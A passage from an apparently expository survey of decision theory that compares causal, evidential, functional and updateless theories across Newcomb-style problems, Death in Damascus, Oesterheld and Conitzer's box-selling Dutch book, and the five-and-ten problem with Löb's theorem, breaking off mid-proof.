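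Once in the city, EDT and CDT agents would see that they gain nothing by paying, so they would keep their money. They know this in the desert and can't sincerely promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves them there. These agents lose $990,000 on average. FDT and UDT agents pay, and lose an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. With these payoffs, paying is the better policy if the driver's accuracy is even slightly above 50%.

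The desert problem has the same structure as the problem with transparent boxes. In both, the agent receives something worth $1,000,000 because somebody predicted that she would then give up $1,000. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that they do so because the desert story has moral overtones, and they put little trust in intuitions that change with the framing.

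The equivalence can also support the opposite conclusion. If the agent feels she owes the driver something, then paying has a value to her that the $1,000 doesn't reflect, and CDT may recommend paying too. The case is a test of decision theories only if she is entirely selfish, as Arbital stipulates. A reader who takes that stipulation seriously may decide that a selfish agent should keep the money.

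### A coin that has already landed

In both of these cases, agents who give up the $1,000 nearly always get the $1,000,000. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), agents who pay get nothing in return. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 only if it had predicted that she would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks her for the $100.

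Paying won't get her anything, so EDT and CDT agents refuse. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. FDT and UDT agents therefore pay, and would do so as long as Omega's accuracy was above 50.5%. LessWrong points out that EDT and CDT agents would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss, so their preferences are inconsistent over time. It adds that an AI system with this inconsistency has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

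The argument from winnings is a weaker case for paying here. Among the people whom Omega asks for money, those who pay end up $100 poorer than those who refuse. Payers do better only if the average includes people whose coin came up heads. The dispute about fairness also applies here. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, a problem is fair under a theory that updates if the payoff depends only on what the agent does given what she actually observed. Under an updateless theory, the payoff may also depend on what she would have done if she had observed something else. Omega's payoff does depend on that, so the problem is unfair by the narrower standard.

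A symmetrical version makes refusing look worse. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if the coin had landed the other way. People who always pay gain $9,900 on every toss, while people who always refuse get nothing. An EDT agent pays, because her paying is strong evidence that she would also have paid if the coin had landed the other way. A CDT agent still refuses, because handing over the money doesn't cause Omega's payment.

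### Keeping a secret

The same trade-off can arise with agents more ordinary than Omega. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Whether or not she does, Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoffs are highest when he states his true belief. He knows how Alice thinks, but he is in the next room and can't read her face. Alice has four policies to choose from.

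| With a Low card | With a High card | Loss if Low | Loss if High | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show | Show | 0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Show | Hide | 0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Hide | Show | 0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Hide | Hide | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

If Alice follows EDT or CDT and draws a Low card, she shows it and loses nothing. But if she always does this, Bob will infer that any card she hides is High, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a High card. If she always hides her card, Bob can only say 0.5, and she loses 25 cents whichever card she draws. Committing to hide therefore halves her average loss. UDT recommends hiding even when Alice sees a Low card and could save 25 cents by showing it. A familiar example of this problem is someone who says "no comment" only when the truth is embarrassing, which lets listeners infer the truth.

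### A letter about termites

EDT did better than CDT in the symmetrical version of Omega's offer, but it does worse in XOR blackmail. ("XOR" means "exclusive or", which holds when exactly one of two statements is true.) An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor that never errs finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay it $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. It sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or if there are termites and she won't. The letter explains this rule.

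| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | Letter comes; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 |
| She would refuse | No letter; she loses nothing | Letter comes; she loses $1,000,000 |

Suppose the letter arrives. An EDT agent reasons that if she pays, there are no termites and she loses only $1,000, while if she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000, so she pays. A CDT agent refuses because the termites are either there or not, whatever she does now, and paying would waste $1,000. An FDT agent also refuses, but she reasons that if her procedure returned "pay", this would change the circumstances in which the letter comes, not how likely her house is to have termites.

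Suppose 10% of houses are infested, among payers and refusers alike. Refusers lose $100,000 on average. Payers lose $100,900, because 90% of them receive the letter and pay $1,000. The predictor writes only to payers with sound houses and refusers with infested ones, so among people who receive the letter, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000. A defender of EDT could cite this difference as a reason to pay, but the predictor's selection makes the comparison as misleading as the raw attendance records were for the commuter.

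Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly and already expects to pay. Self-knowledge therefore doesn't prevent EDT's mistake here, though it might in the smoking lesion problem. An EDT agent who chose a policy before any letter came would refuse to pay, because her policy is no evidence about termites. She makes the mistake only if she conditions on both the letter and her act.

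### Choosing before looking

FDT and UDT agents do well in these problems because they judge a response by its average result over all the situations they might have been in, weighted by their prior beliefs. They still use what they observe. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objects that judging by the prior gives bad advice. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has tasted both and now prefers hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility by her prior, but she should obviously choose hummus.

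Abram Demski replies in a comment that the best policy by the agent's prior is to choose whichever sandwich she turns out to like. This seems a complete answer, because following the best policy gives the same result as updating unless the outcome in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another, as it does with Omega.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that to get this benefit, an agent must both choose a rule and stop conditioning on its observations. If it chose a rule while still conditioning on seeing the full box, it would choose one that takes both boxes. An updateless version of CDT also takes only one box when the boxes are transparent, so FDT's logical notion of causation isn't needed here. Updateless CDT still defects against a twin, however.

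The published formula for FDT selects one output at a time, so an agent who sees a full box also has to estimate what she would do if it were empty. If she assigns probability q to taking both boxes in that case, she values taking one box at 990,000 + 10q and taking both at 10,010 + 990q. She therefore takes one box for any value of q.

In the card game, however, her guess can matter. If Alice expects to show every card, hiding only the Low ones would still cost her 50 cents on average, and so would hiding only the High ones. She therefore has no reason to change if she chooses one output at a time. An agent who chooses a whole policy compares all four rows of the table and hides both cards. Yudkowsky and Soares think that choosing whole policies makes a difference only in problems with several agents. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes FDT as a generalisation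 of Dai's UDT.

### When the prior leaves something out

The obvious drawback of updatelessness is that the agent sometimes does worse in the world she is actually in. When she hands Omega the $100, she knows that the coin came up tails and that she will never get the $10,000.

Her choices also depend heavily on her prior. Suppose there is a second predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. With a policy of paying Omega, she gains $4,950 on average if she is going to meet Omega, but misses out on $10,000 if she is going to meet the second predictor. Refusing is therefore the better policy if she initially thought she was more than about half as likely to meet the second predictor as to meet Omega. She should then refuse Omega because of a predictor that she now knows she hasn't met. If she initially overestimated the chance of meeting the second predictor, meeting Omega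 doesn't correct the mistake.

In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky defends updatelessness as the kind of thinking that prevents information from harming an agent. For an updateless agent, learning means reacting to news as its past self would have wanted, which assumes that its past self had a view on how to react. But an agent much smaller than its world will meet possibilities it has never considered, and its prior doesn't determine how to respond to them.

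LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, accepts that UDT "in some senses, does not learn". It says that UDT works well in clearly defined problems to which the prior gives a high probability. The proposed repair is to let some probabilities change without fully updating on the evidence. (The infra-Bayesian update rule is another compromise, which keeps account of outcomes that the agent has ruled out.)

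*Open-minded updatelessness*, a 2023 post, develops a version of updatelessness in which an agent specifies a new prior when it becomes aware of something it had never conceived of. An adversary could exploit this by choosing what to bring to the agent's attention. The post shows that when awareness can grow, an agent can't in general be both optimal by its prior and safe from exploitation. Specifying a new prior after the fact also takes some honesty, because someone who first hears of Omega when it asks her for $100 has no earlier policy to consult and can keep the money by deciding that she would have refused.

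### The bomb

In MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a live bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her to predict her choice. It put a bomb in Left if it predicted that she would take Right, and otherwise left the box empty. Its note says that it predicted Right. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

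EDT and CDT recommend taking Right and paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left because, if her procedure returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, and there would be no bomb. Judged in advance, a policy of taking Left carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of death, while a policy of taking Right almost certainly costs $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse for her than losing $10²⁶. People routinely accept much larger risks than 1 in 10²⁴ to save $100, but she can see the bomb, so the risk she is being asked to accept is no longer tiny.

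MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each of her options will bring should take the one that brings the most utility. He regards this as one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory, and FDT violates it in Bomb. But the principle also rules out leaving $1,000 in a transparent box and, for a selfish hitchhiker, paying the driver. A reader who thinks the hitchhiker should pay therefore can't use the principle against FDT.

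Demski compares the objection to the complaint of a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. He also argues that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that theorists should judge agents by how well they do under that arrangement. Agents who would take Left almost never see a bomb. The comparison is only partly apt, because the agent, unlike the gambler, can still avoid the loss by paying $100. A defender of FDT has to say that being an agent who seldom meets bombs means giving up that option.

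Another comment points out that the advice depends on what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The simulation then takes Left, so the real agent nearly always finds no bomb. If the predictor errs and she does find one, she takes Right, pays $100 and lives. UDT agrees with intuition in this version. It conflicts with intuition only if the predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing a bomb, a condition that *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* (2026) stipulates.

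If the simulation also saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she cares only about her own fate, she should decide as if she were real and take Right, because a simulation would end as soon as it chose. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter considers this a problem for applying UDT to humans but not to AI systems, which could be built without such values.

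MacAskill prefers to treat how to act and what sort of agent to be as separate questions. An agent following what he calls global CDT applies CDT to both, so it can be right for her to become someone who would pay the driver but wrong to pay once she has arrived. Demski replies that EDT and CDT agents who could choose a procedure for later problems would often choose FDT over their own theory, while FDT agents would keep theirs.

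*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by stressing that the agent and the predictor run the same decision procedure. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* treats the debate over Bomb as an impasse and suggests that the two sides are trying to do different things. That seems right, because both sides can agree that taking Left is the better policy to have adopted and that it will now kill the agent, but they disagree about which of these facts makes a choice rational.

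### Blackmail for a dollar

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who demands $1,000 from her victim. She uses a computer program that will publish a secret if the victim doesn't pay, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. She runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. EDT and CDT agents would pay, so she blackmails them. An FDT agent refuses even after receiving the demand, because if the agent's decision procedure chose to refuse, the blackmailer would probably not have made the demand. Suppose the blackmailer has probability e of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay. Refusing then costs an average of e × $1,000,000, while paying costs $1,000, so FDT agents refuse if e is below 0.001 and pay if it is higher.

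In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz lowers the blackmailer's demand to $1 and supposes that the victim will never face such a demand again. "Of course you should pay!" he writes, because she can no longer avoid being blackmailed. With $1,000,000 at stake, an FDT agent would refuse only if the blackmailer's error rate were below one in a million, though Schwarz does assume that the blackmailer is extremely reliable. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

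Schwarz therefore turns to the claim that FDT agents do better. Of two agents being blackmailed, the one who pays does far better than the one who refuses. FDT agents do better on average only if the average also counts agents who escaped blackmail because they would have refused. A LessWrong commenter replied that the person receiving the demand might be hypothetical, a version of the agent that exists only in the blackmailer's forecast. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The commenter's objection has some force if the blackmailer forecasts by running a detailed simulation, but not if she relies on a rough idea of the victim's character.

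In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he might never have been born, so an FDT agent in his position has children and is miserable. A CDT agent in his position doesn't have them and lives a better life. A commenter objected that FDT makes the man's existence more likely. Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. Whether they do better on average seems to depend on whether the average should include people who are never born.

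Schwarz would rather keep CDT and change what the agent wants. A CDT agent that is proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to submission will refuse to pay, and blackmailers who can predict this won't threaten it. A CDT agent that cares about its twin as much as itself will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. It would still take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours. Pride is probably closer than FDT to how people resist threats, but it doesn't vary with the blackmailer's accuracy. If the blackmailer mistakenly threatens 1% of refusers, an FDT agent pays the $1,000, while a proud agent refuses and loses $10,000 on average.

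## Predictions that count against the predicted choice

A CDT agent who becomes sure that she will take both of Newcomb's boxes concludes that Box B is probably empty, but she still prefers to take both. In some other problems, whichever act she expects to choose, the prediction of that act makes her prefer a different one.

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the standard example in 1978, adapting a much older story. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death had expected to find him. Death works from an appointment book based on highly reliable predictions, and a person dies only if the book names the right city.

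Suppose that surviving is worth $1,000, travel is free and the book is never wrong. Let s be the agent's probability that she will stay in Damascus. It is also her probability that Death will be there, because the book matches her choice. A CDT agent holds Death's location fixed when she compares her options, so

E(U | do(stay)) = 1,000 · (1 − s)

E(U | do(flee)) = 1,000 · s

If she starts out 90% sure that she will stay, her deliberation might go like this:

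| Probability that she stays | Value of staying | Value of fleeing | What she now prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $100 | $900 | Fleeing |
| 0.2 | $800 | $200 | Staying |
| 0.7 | $300 | $700 | Fleeing |
| 0.5 | $500 | $500 | Neither |

Whenever she prefers one city, she has reason to think she will go there, and so to think that Death will too. Philosophers call this decision instability. As long as travel is free, the instability does her no harm, since she dies either way.

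*Cheating Death in Damascus* adds a $1 fare for travelling to Aleppo. Fleeing is then worth 1,000s − 1 dollars, and a CDT agent is indifferent at s = 0.5005, where she values each option at $499.50. If she settles the tie at random, she pays the fare and dies in Aleppo almost half the time. EDT and FDT agents both stay and die in Damascus without paying the fare. The EDT agent stays because she expects $0 from staying and −$1 from fleeing. The FDT agent stays because if her procedure returned "flee", the book would list Aleppo.

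### Ratifiable choices

A choice is ratifiable if it is still causally best once the agent expects to make it. Let K stand for the facts she can't affect, such as Death's location, and let U(a, K) be the utility of act a given those facts. Act a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b,

Σ P(K | A = a) · U(a, K) ≥ Σ P(K | A = a) · U(b, K)

Both sums run over the possible facts K, and both use the beliefs she would have if she expected to choose a.

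In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, an agent who expects to take both boxes values doing so at $11,000 and taking one at $10,000, so taking both is ratifiable. If she expects to take one, she values that at $990,000 and taking both at $991,000, so taking one isn't. Ratifiability is therefore no guarantee of a good result. (Some learning algorithms can settle only on ratifiable policies.)

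Neither act is ratifiable in Damascus. Huttegger's account of deliberation brought EDT into agreement with CDT in Newcomb's problem. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, deliberation in Newcomb's problem reaches the same conclusion however the agent's beliefs change along the way, but in Damascus the conclusion depends on how they change. Reconciling the theories in Damascus therefore requires further, questionable assumptions.

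### Deliberating to a tie

Causal theorists have mostly responded with Skyrms's model of gradual deliberation. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, explains that on this model the agent's beliefs in Damascus approach the tie. They approach it directly if they change continuously, but if they change in separate steps they may swing back and forth first, and settle if the swings get smaller. At the tie, her calculations give her no reason to change her mind again.

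It is less clear what she should do at the tie. Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, starts from a maxim he names after Édith Piaf, under which nobody who decides rationally can tell in advance that she will regret her choice. He first uses it against EDT, because an EDT agent who takes one box in Newcomb's problem knows that, whatever the boxes contain, she would wish she had taken both if she saw the contents. But a CDT agent who settles on either city in Death in Damascus also foresees regret. Arntzenius's solution is that a rational agent must already be at the tie when she decides, and should make a mixed choice, which gives each act a probability. In the version with the fare, she would stay with probability 0.5005.

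Joyce reaches the tie differently, by arguing that an agent should use all the relevant information freely available to her. Each calculation gives her more until the options tie, and then she may pick either. Armendt thinks CDT needs no such additions. He holds that its advice at each moment is correct for the beliefs the agent has then, and that she may reasonably stop early because deliberation takes time. His practical rule for problems like this is "just pick". These accounts differ about when the agent is ready to act, but all permit her to pay the fare.

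In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that in many such cases the mixed-choice proposal depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively prefers Joyce's proposal. A mixed choice also helps only if the predictor can't foresee its outcome. Levinstein and Soares assume that Death can foresee the result of any coin the agent tosses in her head, so the agent dies anyway.

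In Ahmed's version of the story, travel is free again, and a merchant offers her a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she will buy it but not how it will land. Buying it gives her an even chance of survival, worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, and if she doesn't buy it she will certainly die. A CDT agent also values the coin at $499, but she turns it down because she always values at least one of staying and fleeing at $500 or more, as the table shows. EDT and FDT agents buy it. Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed causal theorists would refuse the coin, and they allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying it.

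A predictor can also punish randomising, since the decision to toss a coin may be as predictable as any other, even if the result of the toss isn't. In a version by the philosopher Paul Weirich, Death foresees that the man will choose at random, ignores the appointment book and finds him wherever he is.

Levinstein and Soares therefore add a case that doesn't depend on ties or coins. The agent can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she talks with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

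| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing is worse than either alternative, so a CDT agent never climbs and ends up with nothing. EDT and FDT agents climb, expect Death to be there, and get $500. This result is unlikely to persuade a committed two-boxer, because she would have to give up dominance, the principle in dispute in Newcomb's problem, to accept it. But she would have to defend choosing between two cities when she knows she will die in whichever she picks.

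### Egan's button and the shaky gun

The philosopher Andy Egan used unstable cases as counterexamples to CDT in 2007. In Psychopath Button, pressing a button kills every psychopath. The agent would like that, unless she is one herself. She is confident that she isn't, but she also believes that only a psychopath would press. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, puts the value of pressing at 10 if she isn't a psychopath and −90 if she is. Doing nothing is worth 0. If q is her probability of being a psychopath, then

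E(U | do(press)) = 10 − 100q

At q = 0.05, pressing is worth 5, so CDT appears to recommend it. Egan objects that pressing is plainly irrational, because an agent who presses should expect it to kill her.

The causal theorists answer that Egan uses an out-of-date q. As the agent leans towards pressing, q rises and pressing looks terrible, but if she then leans against it, q falls and pressing looks attractive again. Pressing and not pressing look equally good when q is 0.1, at which point she is 90% inclined to do nothing.

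Armendt makes this reply about Egan's Murder Lesion, in which Mary may shoot a rival but knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. He thinks the intuition that she shouldn't shoot comes from stopping after the first step of her deliberation. At that point she has noticed that shooting would be a sign of the lesion, but not yet that holding back would be a sign of good aim.

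The reply rebuts the charge that under CDT she should simply press the button or shoot, but it doesn't explain why she should ever do either. At the tie in Schwarz's example, the agent presses one time in ten. If whatever breaks the tie is a sign of psychopathy, everyone who presses dies, and she averages 0.1 × (−90) = −9, whereas doing nothing would give her 0. If a chance process unrelated to psychopathy breaks the tie, only a tenth of those who press are psychopaths, and the average is 0. The defence therefore works only if the tie-break is uninformative, much as the traveller needed a coin that Death couldn't predict.

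Ahmed objects that causal theorists can't avoid recommending the button. In his example, a second button also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it costs a small fee and isn't evidence of psychopathy. Pressing the second button is better than doing nothing, and under CDT pressing the first is better than pressing the second, since it does the same thing without the fee. So pressing the first should be better than doing nothing. Schwarz replies that the value of pressing the first button depends on the alternatives. An agent choosing between the two buttons comes to expect that she will press the first and that she is a psychopath, so she values pressing it at −90. When the alternative is doing nothing, she values it at 0. This seems right, because what an agent expects herself to do depends on what else she could do.

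Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's examples add nothing to the case against CDT that Newcomb's problem hadn't already supplied. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* denies that they are counterexamples to CDT, given what causal theorists already accept in Newcomb's problem. Bales (2018), in *Intentions and instability*, holds that Egan's objection fails if an agent chooses between intentions rather than acts.

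FDT avoids the instability because its answer doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do, though it does depend on how psychopathy influences her. Levinstein and Soares treat psychopathy as a disposition to act in certain ways, and her decision procedure determines that disposition. If her procedure returned "press", she would be a psychopath, so she doesn't press.

Murder Lesion is harder. In Joyce's version, 20% of people have the lesion. Among people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and all of these shooters miss. Among people without it, 10% shoot, and all of these shooters hit. A miss is worth −30, a hit 10 and holding back 0. Two thirds of shooters have the lesion, so an EDT agent values shooting at −16.7 and holds back. Levinstein and Soares describe a version in which everyone has a built-in tendency either to shoot or to hold back, which sometimes overrides their decision procedure.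 The lesion makes the tendency to shoot more likely, but overrides are equally common with and without it. An agent whose procedure is in control therefore still has a 20% chance of having the lesion. Shooting is then worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so an FDT agent shoots.

People who shoot still do worse on average, but Levinstein and Soares attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. They acknowledge that filling in the story differently could change the answer. An FDT agent therefore needs to know how the lesion works, which Egan and Joyce don't specify in their stories.

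### Two boxes at a dollar each

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that lets a seller profit from the agent's instability, whereas nobody profits from it in Death in Damascus. The seller has two boxes, B1 and B2, priced at $1 each, and the agent may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the agent wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right with probability 0.75, and the agent knows all this.

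Whichever box he buys, it contains $3 only if she was wrong about him, so on average he makes

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT and FDT agents buy nothing. A CDT agent reasons from his present beliefs about yesterday's prediction. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy B1 or B2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. B1 contains money unless she predicted B1, so

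P(money in B1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in B2) = p₀ + p₁

The three probabilities sum to 1, so these two add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. One of them must therefore be at least ½, and he expects to gain at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying the corresponding box. He would gain $0 by declining, so he buys.

Once the buyer has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty and worth only $0.75 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this foreseeable regret to build a Dutch book, a set of deals that guarantees a loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't bind himself to decline on Tuesday, and he expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. An EDT agent who knew it would follow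 CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the problem is Tuesday's purchase.

The argument doesn't extend to every disagreement between CDT and EDT. A reply under *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a post about a related set of bets, points out that adding a bet can change which act is best, and so change what the act is evidence for. It concludes that the bets in the post exploit agents only in problems like Death in Damascus.

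### Whether the buyer can escape

The seller doesn't need to be very accurate, which weakens the defence that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough. Suppose she is right only 60% of the time and puts $2.20 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT buyer still values some box at $0.10 or more above its price, so he buys one and loses $0.12 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people online. By October 2020 it had played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. A seller who had the source code of a deterministic program could predict it perfectly.

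A buyer does better if he chooses a box by tossing an unpredictable coin. He then finds $3 half the time and makes $0.50 on average. But a CDT agent never strictly prefers to toss a coin, and the agent won't be indifferent between the boxes if, say, B1 always contains an extra cent.

The seller can also punish randomising. If she leaves both boxes empty when she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin, he may suspect that they are empty and keep his dollar, so this version doesn't reliably make her money. The punishment works better if she watches him and empties the boxes when she sees him toss a coin. Tossing it then causes a loss of about $1, so a CDT agent won't do it and will buy a box, as in the original problem.

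Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't produce an answer either. If the buyer expects to buy B1, he values B2 at $1.25 or more above its price. If he expects to buy nothing, he values each box that highly. None of his three options is therefore ratifiable. Tossing a coin is also not ratifiable when the seller leaves the boxes empty after predicting that the buyer will randomise.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer apply CDT to the beliefs the buyer had before he deliberated. Schwarz prefers a version in which an option must be best by the buyer's beliefs at the moment of choice. On this version, the buyer should remain undecided, and he makes a profit if the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end. If she can foresee it, no state of mind is stable. In that case, Schwarz finds it intuitive that declining is better than buying, but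 he could also understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any option.

This helps less than it seems to, because the calculation that put some box at $0.50 or more above its price works for any beliefs about the prediction, including those the buyer reaches by deliberating. If he is sure that he will buy a box and thinks he is equally likely to buy either, he values each at exactly $0.50 above its price and declining at $0. Declining is never the best option by his causal calculation, so the judgement that he should decline must have another basis.

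Other repairs change the theory. One has the buyer follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday. He then avoids the Dutch book, because buying nothing is better than paying to cancel, but he still loses $0.25 on the single offer, where there is no earlier decision. Oddly, what an agent should do in Newcomb's problem under this repair depends on whether she had an earlier decision to make. If she decided whether to eat a peppermint the day before the predictor examined her, she should now take one box, because she could have committed herself to that then, but if she had no such decision, she should take both.

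Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider dropping the assumption that the buyer has a single set of probabilities. He might use one set under which B1 is probably empty and another under which B2 is, and judge each option by the set that makes it look worse. He then declines both B1 and B2, but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The drawback is that he turns down two bets even though he is sure that at least one box contains money.

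*Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated* combines deliberation with a theory that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. If a buyer treated an even chance of $3 as a one-in-four chance, he would value a box at 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 and decline. Risk aversion makes him harder to exploit, but a seller who was right 90% of the time could still do it by raising the prize to $5. The buyer would then value a box at 0.25 × $5 − $1 = $0.25, buy it, and lose $0.50 on average.

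A causal theorist may instead accept the loss and question what it proves. CDT agents already want to bind themselves before Newcomb's predictor examines them, and EDT agents before they look into transparent boxes, so this offer isn't the only case of inconsistency over time. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that in those cases, before the agent chooses, she loses her influence over the boxes or her choice stops being evidence about them. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. Their reply seems sound, and in any case the single offer involves only one decision.

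### Losses that someone else can arrange

Every decision theory misses out on some prize, because somebody could always reward the followers of a rival theory. But that doesn't give anyone a general way to make an agent lose money when she is free to walk away. A CDT agent in Newcomb's problem misses the million but still leaves with $1,000, and if she expected Box B to be empty, she wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to take part. The buyer of a box, by contrast, could have kept his dollar by declining the offer.

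The usual defence of two-boxers, that they had worse options than one-boxers, is also weaker here, because when the seller correctly predicts which box the buyer will choose, the other box contains $3. EDT agents decline the offer and do miss a possible gain, since a seller who expects them to decline fills both boxes, and they could make $2 by buying either. But they lose nothing, while the CDT buyer loses $0.25 on average.

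A two-boxer can reasonably say that she will never meet Newcomb's predictor, because the predictor would have to give away millions. But the seller of the boxes profits on average from each sale, and so has a reason to look for CDT agents and repeat the offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the single offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. That description seems fair for agents whose choices others can predict and who can't hide how they break ties.

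EDT has a similar weakness. In XOR blackmail, EDT agents whose houses have no termites each pay $1,000 needlessly, so a greedy predictor has a reason to write to them. Conitzer also published a case in 2015, based on the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which EDT agents accept a guaranteed loss. FDT agents decline the boxes and ignore the termite letter. They do give Omega $100 when its coin lands tails, but an honest Omega can't profit from them because it loses an average of $4,950 per toss.

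## Agents that can prove what they will do

FDT agents do well in many of these problems because they consider what would happen if their decision procedure returned different answers, including ones it may not return. A program that knows its own code may be able to work out which answer it will return, and supposing any other answer then contradicts something it knows. This can cause trouble even when nobody is predicting the agent.

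In the five-and-ten problem, an agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. Obviously it should take the $10. But to reach that conclusion by comparing its options, it has to evaluate a choice that it isn't going to make. Suppose the agent is already certain that it will take the $5. An EDT agent evaluates the $10 by conditioning on taking it:

P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(gets $10 and takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0

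The result is undefined, so the agent has nothing to compare with the $5. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that this happens to any deterministic agent with an accurate enough description of its world, since every act but one has probability zero.

CDT avoids the division because an intervention sets the act to a new value, however unlikely that value was. But CDT needs a causal graph with a single node for the act, and an accurate description of a machine contains transistors rather than a node labelled "act". Soares and Fallenstein note that drawing a boundary around the agent may be hard if it runs on several computers.

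### A proof that makes itself true

An agent might instead search for proofs about what each act leads to. It could use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about what a program outputs and about what PA itself can prove. Let □φ stand for "PA can prove φ".

Mathematicians trust PA to prove only truths, so one might expect PA to prove □φ → φ ("if PA can prove φ, then φ is true") for every sentence φ. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, shows that it can't. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the theorem in this form:

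If PA proves (□φ → φ), then PA proves φ.

PA can therefore prove "if PA proves φ, then φ" only if it can prove φ itself. When φ is a contradiction, this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

Consider an agent that spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes the $5 it gets x, and if it takes the $10 it gets y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

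1. Suppose PA can prove P, and the agent searches for long enough to find the proof.
2. The agent then takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. The first half of P is true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
4. The second half is also true. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
5. So if PA can prove P, then P is true. PA can prove this too, since the argument uses only the agent's code and the payoffs.
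6. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove P.

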